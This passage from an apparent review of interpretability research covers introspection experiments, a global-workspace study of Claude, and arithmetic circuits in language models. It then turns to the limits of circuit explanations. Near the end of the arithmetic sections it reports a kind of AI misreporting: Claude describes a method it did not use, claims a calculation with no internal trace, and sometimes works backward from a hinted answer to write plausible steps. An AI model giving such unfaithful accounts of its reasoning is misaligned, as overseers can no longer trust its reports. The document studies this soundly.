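In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to say an out-of-place word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, the model more often said the word was intentional. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread only after the word, did not have a similar effect. The model apparently checks the word against its earlier activations. Injection worked best at a different layer here than in the test of noticing injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

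Lindsey did not identify either mechanism. Models might detect injected thoughts through a circuit that responds when activations are unusual for the context. Such a circuit could signal an anomaly without identifying the injected thought.

Later studies therefore measured detection and identification separately. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model. Both detected many injections and gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials, but they often named the wrong concept, and "apples" was a frequent guess. The paper attributes the results at some layers to a bias toward answering yes to the particular prompt used.

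Detection also varies greatly between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts, and the model detected 242 of them in at least 32% of trials. A linear formula based only on the injected vector predicted 44% of the variation in detection rates. This suggests that the model is sensitive to some directions in its activations and not others, so a success rate depends heavily on which concepts researchers choose.

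A model may also detect an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened. But converting activations from its intermediate layers directly into word probabilities revealed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last few layers. After the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Identification improved less. The model's answers gave 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, out of a maximum of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17.

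These results are better evidence that models can detect interference than that they can read their own thoughts. They also show that a prompt can change the score substantially, since the document affected the reports far more than most differences between models would.

### The part of a concept that a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that makes a concept available for report. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its processing unconsciously and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace shared by many processes. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

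Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the last layer at the same position and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. Leaving out some rescaling, the lens gives each word a score:

word scores = W × J × activation

J is the matrix of average effects, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next word. A high score for "spider" means the activation tends to make the model say "spider", immediately or later. About 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

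Because the method selects directions by their effect on words, we would expect them to affect what a model reports. Their effect on unspoken steps of reasoning is more informative. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

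The "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer "6". To check, they also swapped the answers. Swapping the unspoken animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to find the animal first and then use it to work out the answer.

They also split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part that the word directions could express and a remainder. The first part made up only 6–7% of the variation. In a task where the model thinks of something in a category, such as a sport, and names it, swapping this part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The injected-thought task gave similar results, but the researchers had begun the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the experiment helps explain how a model names an injected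 concept, not how it notices one.

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A self-report can therefore depend on a different representation from the one that controls the behavior it is supposed to describe.

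The researchers then removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In Sonnet 4.5, removing them across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on the multi-step questions to almost zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

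Removing the word directions from fewer layers also made the model describe its own experience in a more detached, mechanical way. The same thing happened when it described the experience of a fictional person waiting by the phone, so the change doesn't by itself suggest that the original descriptions reported real experiences. The word directions seem to support vivid writing about anyone's experience.

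Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has subjective experience or every feature of the brain's workspace. Their lens finds directions only for single tokens, so it misses many concepts. The experiments changed during outside review. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still evolving in May and June, partly in response to their questions. Outsiders can't repeat the interventions on Claude itself, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's parameters.

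### When the answers were not enough

In the n-back dispute, the rival explanations predicted different errors, so Hu and Lewis could base their argument on the models' answers. The attention weights did not rule out any further explanations.

The study of abstract rules also relied partly on behavioral controls, since its random words had already ruled out remembered associations. But many procedures could still give the right answer for any set of words. If a model chose its answer without first determining which role to repeat, patching between two prompts that both call for "lamp" should not move it toward "rope". Patching did move it toward "rope", which made that explanation unlikely, but the result couldn't distinguish a general symbol from a tag for "first" or "second".

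Changing the prompt could not have provided the same evidence about self-reports, because any prompt that tells a model what state it is in also gives it material for a plausible report. Lindsey avoided this problem by changing the model's state directly, but a crude detector of unusual activations could also have produced the result.

The Spanish passage shows another limit of behavioral tests. A model that names the language correctly and continues in it appears to use the same information for both. Gurnee and colleagues had to change that information inside the model to show that one can change without the other: the model's answer about the language, or the language it writes in.

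## Arithmetic by many heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do arithmetic by combining many heuristics, narrow rules that each respond to one pattern in the numbers and favor certain answers. They call this a "bag of heuristics". It seems to differ from both methods that Millière and Rathkopf contrasted, looking up memorized answers and following one general algorithm.

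"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" studied four open-weight models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, released in April 2024. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right with numbers up to 300. It treats any number below 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the whole answer to "226-68=" in a single forward pass instead of writing one digit at a time, as people do on paper.

### The circuit

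Nikankin and colleagues located the computation by patching. While the model processed "226-68=", they replaced the output of one component with its output on another problem, such as "21+17=". They then measured how far the probabilities of the two answers, 158 and 38, had moved:

effect = ½ × [(rise in P(38)) / (P(38) before) + (fall in P(158)) / (P(158) after)]

If P(38) rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and P(158) falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is ½ × (4 + 2) = 3. Because the measure uses relative changes, the rise of 0.04 contributes more to the effect than the fall of 0.6.

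The circuit they found works in three steps.

1. The first layer's MLP adds information about each number. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, for example, and another for numbers ending in 8.
2. A few attention heads copy information to the last position. One head copies from the first number, one from the second and one from the operator.
3. From layer 16 onward, the MLPs at the last position raise the probability of the right answer.

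The three copying heads don't seem to do any of the arithmetic. When the researchers blocked earlier heads from moving other information into the positions the copying heads read from, the circuit worked as well as before. Probes could accurately recover the right answer only at the last position, from layer 16 onward, so the late MLPs probably compute it.

The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations. Six of the model's 1,024 attention heads were enough for each operation except multiplication, which needed 20 and reached only 0.90. Faithfulness here is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even when it gives a wrong answer a slightly higher logit. An average of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit answers 96% of problems correctly. Nikankin and colleagues also used only problems that the full model had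 answered correctly.

### What the neurons respond to

Most neurons in the late MLPs were unnecessary. The researchers kept the 200 most important in each layer, about 1.5%, and set the others to their average activations, and faithfulness stayed high. That leaves 3,200 neurons for each operation, far too few to store a separate sum in each neuron, because there are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300.

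To find out what a neuron does, the researchers recorded its activation for every pair of numbers and checked which answers its output makes more likely. One neuron in layer 24 is most active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those results. Most of the important neurons fit one of a few kinds of pattern.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| A number or the result is in a range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
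| A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| A number or the result has certain digits | The result has a 5 in the tens place |
| The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, the neuron favors 0 |
| The result is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, and they often pass on information for later neurons instead of favoring particular answers.

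An automatic procedure matched neurons to patterns. For a pattern that covered 1,000 problems, for example, it selected the 1,000 problems on which the neuron was most active. For neurons that promote answers directly, it instead selected the 1,000 on which the neuron did most to promote the correct answer. The neuron counted as a match if the pattern covered at least 60% of the selected problems. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one pattern. The standard allows many mismatches, but a neuron that responded at random would fall well short of it for a pattern such as "the result is divisible by 8", which would cover only about one in eight of the selected problems.

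The heuristics combine somewhat like votes. Suppose four of them apply to 226 − 68, and each adds 2 to the logit of every answer it promotes.

| Rule about the result | 155 | 158 | 168 | 458 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Has a 5 in the tens place | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

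No single rule picks out 158, but together they make it e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as 155 or 458.

### Removing the heuristics

If this account is right, removing one kind of heuristic should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems it covers. Nikankin and colleagues tested each heuristic by setting all of its neurons to zero, using 100 problems it covered and 100 it did not, all of which the intact model had answered correctly. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on the others. If zeroing the neurons had only disrupted the model in general, accuracy should have fallen about equally on both sets.

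Most answers did not change when one heuristic was removed. In the example above, 158 still scores highest if either the rule about the tens place or the one about remainders is removed, but it ties with 155 without "ends in 8" and with 458 without the range. The neurons also respond imperfectly, so the answers to some problems that a heuristic covers never depended on its neurons.

In a second test, the researchers removed several heuristics at once. For each problem, they worked out from its numbers which heuristics should apply, and removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to heuristics that shouldn't apply. The results were similar in the other three models.

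This is good evidence that different neurons matter for different problems and that the researchers can predict which, but weaker evidence that they labeled the patterns correctly. The procedure had classified many neurons partly by the problems on which they favored the right answer, so removing them was likely to hurt performance on those problems under almost any label.

### Errors and training

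A model might get a problem wrong because too few heuristics cover it, or because the heuristics that cover it are too weak. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. Those neurons' total contribution to the right answer was lower, which supports the second, but the difference was slight.

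The researchers also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, a 2023 model, from step 23,000 to step 143,000 of its training. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. In each earlier version, the neurons that lasted to the end accounted on average for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

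But even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B got only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions right. It did better on division, where half the answers are 0. Its training history is therefore weak evidence of how a model becomes good at arithmetic.

Nikankin and colleagues warn that their result may depend on tokenization. All four models can read several digits as one token, but the methods people learn at school require separating the digits. A model that reads one digit at a time might use a different method. The researchers also defined the patterns themselves, and they could not recognize any pattern in some important neurons.

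### Adding with waves

To respond to results ending in 8, a neuron needs information about the last digit, and getting that information takes some arithmetic. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already suggested how a model might do this. They gave GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, further training on adding numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy on sums it had not seen.

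Some of its components favored every number near the right answer. Others favored every number with the right remainder, such as all the even ones. Both kinds of preference are approximately waves along the number line. In simplified form, the score of a candidate answer n, when the right sum is s, is

score(n) = sum over periods T of w × cos(2π(n − s) / T)

where w is the weight of each wave. Zhou and colleagues call the corresponding dimensions of the activations Fourier features, after the mathematics of splitting signals into waves.

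In 15 + 93 = 108, a wave with period 2 gives +1 to even numbers and −1 to odd ones. A wave with period 10 is highest at numbers ending in 8. A wave with period 520 is highest at 108, but it gives 107 a value of 0.9999, so it barely separates the two. The waves with long periods narrow the answer to numbers near 108, and those with short periods distinguish 108 from its neighbors.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of the components' outputs. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

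| Filtered out | From the MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 36% | 99% | 6% |
| Fast waves | 98% | 78% | 27% |

The MLPs supply most of the slow waves that matter, but the MLPs and the attention layers both supply fast ones. Filtering fast waves out of the MLPs alone hardly changed accuracy, presumably because the attention layers compensated.

The errors also fit the account. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model often missed by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6.

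GPT-2-XL learned to represent numbers from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on addition alone, it developed no fast waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54%, but it reached 100% when they gave it fixed number vectors from the pretrained model.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at models whose activations they couldn't see. Wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were always off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2. They hypothesize that these models use Fourier features too. But a model that added column by column and omitted a carry would also be off by 10 or 100, so these errors don't show which method the models use.

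### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without further training. They propose that the models represent a number a as a point on a helix, a kind of spiral staircase:

activation ≈ C × [a, and for each T in 2, 5, 10 and 100: cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)]

The formula uses a fitted matrix, C, and nine quantities. The first quantity tracks the size of the number. The other eight place the number on four circles, one of which gives its last digit.

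To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced the real activation with the formula's approximation and measured how much the logit of the correct sum rose. At the best layer, the approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for the nine directions that captured the most variation in the activations. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no causal effect, which suggests that the formula wasn't just flexible enough to fit anything.

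Adding then becomes a matter of turning a dial. On a dial with ten marks, each step is 36°. In 36 + 59, the last digits put the numbers at 6 × 36° = 216° and 9 × 36° = 324°. The total is 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the mark for 5, and 95 does end in 5. A network that has only the cosines and sines could combine them with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For the two angles above, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) ≈ −1, the cosine of 180°. Other researchers had named this method the Clock.

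In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark hypothesize that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use the identity, but they could not determine exactly how these MLPs build the sum. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

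The helix may not account for all arithmetic either. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, patching in the helix did worse than patching in the nine directions with the most variation.

### How far the accounts agree

The heuristics and the helix can describe the same neuron. A neuron that reads the ten-mark dial for the sum will be most active when the dial is near one particular mark, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic for results with a certain last digit. The Fourier account would explain how the neuron gets its information, and the heuristic account would explain how the neuron uses it. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as part of a more complex mechanism.

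The accounts differ on whether the model computes the sum in one place before the late neurons act. If it does, changing the sum's helix should change what all those neurons respond to, whereas there is no single place to change if each neuron works from the original two numbers. The evidence for a shared sum is good in GPT-J and weaker in the Llama model. The two studies also used different problems and prompts. GPT-J got 80.5% right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, which used numbers up to 99 and added instructions to the prompt, but only 23% of additions right in the other study, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions.

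Later work mostly supports a mixture. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. It finds them even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token, which partly answers the worry about tokenization, since these models separate the digits internally when their input doesn't. The paper presents this as evidence of a structured process and not merely heuristics, although neurons implementing a heuristic about the tens digit would also belong to one of these groups.

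*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the two accounts layer by layer in Llama-3-8B. It also reviews studies of other models with about 7 billion parameters. Those studies found attention heads that handle carries, and separate stages for adding columns and passing on the carry.

Tokenization seems to affect which method a network learns. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained from scratch on addition develop circular representations when the answer takes several tokens. In 1,750 + 2,600 = 4,350, the last three digits come from (750 + 600) modulo 1,000, so the network has to learn sums that wrap around. When the answer is one token, several strategies work, and the one the network learns varies with the training procedure. This may be why Zhou and colleagues' network, which gave one-token answers, developed no fast waves when it was trained only on addition.

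*Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication, describes two more studies of arithmetic errors. Štefánik and colleagues found that a model's accuracy depends on how closely its representation of the answer follows sine waves. Wen and colleagues attribute off-by-one errors in sums of very long numbers to noise that pushes an internal carry signal across a boundary between digits. Like Nikankin and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers, both results fit a model that has a suitable method but carries it out imprecisely.

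### Small networks and Othello

Nanda and colleagues first found the Clock in small transformers they had trained only on modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that such a network usually becomes simpler when it replaces its memorized sums with a more compact method. No such simplification appeared in Pythia, which kept accumulating heuristics.

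Even small transformers trained on the same task, modular addition, don't all learn the same algorithm. Some learn one called the Pizza. A compact method can also be incomplete. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a one-layer transformer, studied by Quirke and Barez, that adds five-digit numbers but fails on rare problems like 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through several columns. An ordinary test set would probably not include such a problem, but someone who knew how the network handled carries could have written one.

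In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer learned modular addition with numbers and with variables that stand for numbers. Attention first finds the value of each variable, and the same circuit then does the addition in both cases. One would expect this kind of reuse from a general procedure, but the network learned it on a narrow task.

Othello-GPT, the board-game transformer whose moves changed when Li and colleagues edited its board representation, may be closer to the language models. In 2024, a group led by the pseudonymous jylin, whose work Nikankin and colleagues cite, concluded that it predicts legal moves with many heuristics. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because the network could use many local rules to work out what is on each square and more of them to predict a legal move from the squares.

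Heuristics also suit Othello better than arithmetic. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, and a board of 64 squares has a limited number of lines, so a long enough list of rules can cover every position. Nikankin and colleagues point out that no heuristic is likely to work for every sum, but a large collection can do well on numbers from 0 to 300. Whether this counts as being able to add depends partly on how far beyond that range a tester expects the ability to extend.

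### Claude's method and its explanation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from late 2024, using the replacement model and graphs from *Circuit Tracing*. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. The paths then combined to give 95. This method doesn't need a separate carrying step because if the estimate narrows the sum to between 90 and 99, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

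The component for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a list of references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal came out in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. One would not expect an entry in a table of memorized sums to help with dates in a reference list.

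When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but have to develop their own way of getting the answer in a single pass. A tester relying on the correct answer and sensible explanation would have wrongly concluded that Claude carries the 1.

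The same explanation could be accurate when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The circuits described here all produce an answer in a single forward pass, in models from 2019 to 2024, but current models do much of their mathematics by writing out long chains of reasoning. If a model writes "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1" before it answers, it can use the carried digit. Heuristics may still produce the 15, but the written steps could be part of how the model reaches its answer.

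Researchers have to check whether a model's written steps reflect how it reached its answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers saw it compute the square root of 64 internally, as its written reasoning implied. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. If the prompt suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backward from it to write steps that led to it.

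Finding no trace of a calculation is only moderate evidence that Claude didn't do one, because the method captures a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. Understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human work, and a modern model's reasoning can run to thousands of words.

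## When an explanation is incomplete or not unique

The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96, but a circuit with a high average can still fail on exactly the items that matter for a claim about a capacity.

Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit for false-belief stories and tests it on 100 items. In 80 of them, the character knows where the object is, and in the other 20, the character has a false belief about it. The circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 96 items, and the four exceptions are all false-belief items.

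| Items | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and reality agree | 80 of 80 | 100% |
| False belief | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| All | 96 of 100 | 96% |

Only the 20 false-belief items can distinguish tracking beliefs from reporting where the object is. The estimate for those items is much less certain, because a 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%. The four misses may also have something in common. If they are all stories in which someone lies to the character, the model probably handles lies by a computation that the circuit doesn't include.

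### What circuit tracing leaves out

Circuit tracing shows where its explanation is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues reported that their replacement model gave the same answer as the original model in about half of cases. Each graph includes error terms that make up the difference, so it always adds up to the original model's output. Because the method guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the features are right. Nothing in the graph leads into an error term, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can't trace it any further.

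Suppose the logit of "basket" is 4 higher than that of "box". Features that seem to track John's belief contribute 2.5 of this difference, and the error terms contribute the other 1.5. Either contribution alone would make the model answer "basket". The researcher has found one mechanism that supports the right answer, but the error terms could contain a lookup that also supports it.

Researchers at Anthropic estimated in 2025 that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples only from these successes, so the examples may not be typical of how the model works. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using such methods for safety.

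A gap in one part of an explanation doesn't invalidate findings about another part. If an intervention on the original model confirms a connection in the graph, that connection is real, however large the error terms are. The gap matters when someone concludes that the model uses no other route.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even an explanation with no gaps may have competitors that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competitors in networks so small that they could check the possibilities one by one. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as these two:

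- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They first searched for circuits, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. They ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then asked what logical step each neuron in a circuit could be performing. A neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", but "A and B" if the cutoff is 1.5. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

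They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that match its variables, as Prakash and colleagues did for beliefs. Both algorithms they tried reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and together the two matched the network in 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading.

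Some of these explanations are nearly the same, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection. The 85 circuits therefore amount to fewer than 85 distinct explanations of how the network works. But the two algorithms that perfectly fit the XOR network describe different computations, so that ambiguity is harder to dismiss.

Language models may have less of this problem, because a network that does many things has fewer alternative explanations for each. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations per operation, though the decline stopped at about four. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects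 the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets engineers predict and control a model, they may not care that another would work equally well.

This reply helps a psychological tester only in some cases. If one explanation includes a record of what John saw and another includes only a lookup of similar stories, the tester can't ignore the choice between them, because that choice is the original question. But if every explanation that fits includes a record of what John saw, the tester can accept that the model keeps such a record without knowing which explanation is right.

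### When the map does the computing

The match between an algorithm and a network also depends on how researchers translate activations into the algorithm's variables. The translation is usually a rotation of the activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this translation an alignment map. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions.

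1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

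Sutter and colleagues argue that all five are reasonable for real models, though the third can fail in theory. The earlier arithmetic task illustrates how such a map can work. One network in that task stored the answer to (a + b) × c for every combination of numbers, and patching revealed this. Suppose that just before this network retrieves an answer, it holds only an arbitrary entry number, such as 317 for the input 2, 3, 4 and 502 for 2, 5, 4.

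A researcher who wants to show that the network computes the sum s = a + b can use a map that translates entry 317 into s = 5, c = 4 and a = 2. The researcher changes s to 7 and translates back. The only input with s = 7, c = 4 and a = 2 is 2, 5, 4, so the map returns entry 502, and the network outputs 28, as the algorithm predicts. But the network never adds a and b, because the addition happens in the map.

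The proof covers only networks that can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on networks that can't. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

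A flexible map aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size, even though their parameters were still random and they could not have learned any method for the task. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest models after full training, although they never learned the task. An untrained model's activations still differ from one sentence to the next, and a flexible map can use those differences to do the remaining computation itself.

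The obvious defense is to restrict the map. A rotation could not have sorted arbitrary entry numbers by their sum, so success with a rotation is stronger evidence about the network. Results from the largest Pythia model support this. The accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Testing on new examples also helps, since the flexible map failed when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in its training data.

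But researchers need a reason to believe the network stores the variable in a form the restricted map can find. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in which linear maps may miss information stored in a nonlinear form, while flexible maps may find any variable researchers look for. They cite the number helix as part of the evidence that networks use nonlinear forms. They know of no principled way to choose between the two kinds of map, and advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear representation. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had partly learned the task themselves.

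### Pathways that are normally dormant

A simple map can mislead too, because an intervention can put a model into a state that it never reaches on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

output = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

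The third unit carries the signal from input to output. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The table shows what happens when the input is 3 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 7.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
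| Nothing | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| The third unit | 3, 0, 7 | 7 |
| The first two units in full | 7, 0, 3 | 3 |
| One direction across the first two units | 5, 2, 3 | 7 |

The direction in the last row points equally along the first and second units. The two runs differ by 4 on the first unit, and patching along this direction splits that difference evenly between the two units, raising each by 2. The second unit now has a value that no input produces, and the output becomes 7. A researcher who saw only this result would conclude that the network stores its input in the first two units.

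Ablation does not expose the error. Removing the diagonal direction from the activations 3, 0, 3 changes them to 1.5, −1.5 and 3, and the output falls from 3 to 0. The direction looks essential, although the network works normally without the first two units. Removing a direction can also activate a dormant pathway, so Steele and colleagues' removal of the belief router is weaker evidence than it first appears.

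Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name is the repeated one, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute almost nothing. They trained a search for a single direction that would make the model choose the wrong name, once in that MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the effect as

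effect = 1 − (lead of the right name after patching) / (lead before patching)

An effect of 0% means no change, and at 100% the lead has disappeared on average.

| What they patched | Effect in the MLP | Effect in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching the whole MLP slightly helped the right name, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that name's lead. When they deleted the part of this direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 14% of the lead. A direction that the model used should have kept most of its effect after this deletion, as the one in the residual stream did, at 128% of the lead.

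MLPs are prone to this illusion because they have more neurons than output dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the neuron space therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, so there are many directions like the first unit in the small network. Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

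Wu and colleagues defended the trained search in a reply. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of the reply's argument is that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and control the model. That is a good defense of using the method to steer a model, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what the model does when nobody intervenes.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

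The results in GPT-2 Small suggest comparing a learned direction with the whole activation that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) made this comparison at 18,221 places in six small models. Each place is one part of a sentence at one layer. A direction trained in the usual way changed the output significantly more than the whole activation did at 16,489 of these places, or 90%.

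They proved that if researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, then approximately

effect of the whole = effect of the learned part + effect of the rest

Patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it only if the rest has an opposing effect. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given a movie review and had to call the movie "great" or "terrible". Just before the output, patching the whole activation had the same effect as switching the entire review. Patching only the learned direction had three times that effect, so the rest of the activation must have had an opposing effect about twice as large as that of switching the review. In normal runs, the two effects always occur together, and only their smaller total reaches the output.

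The excess comes mostly from how researchers train the direction. The usual training rewards any change that makes the desired answer more likely, so it favors directions whose effects the rest of the activation normally cancels. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, it nearly did.

Patching along a learned direction can also make later positions attend more to the patched word. At the verb in the movie review, patching the whole activation at layer 10 had 9% of the effect of switching the review, while patching along the learned direction had 86%. Holding attention at its original values removed almost all of this difference.

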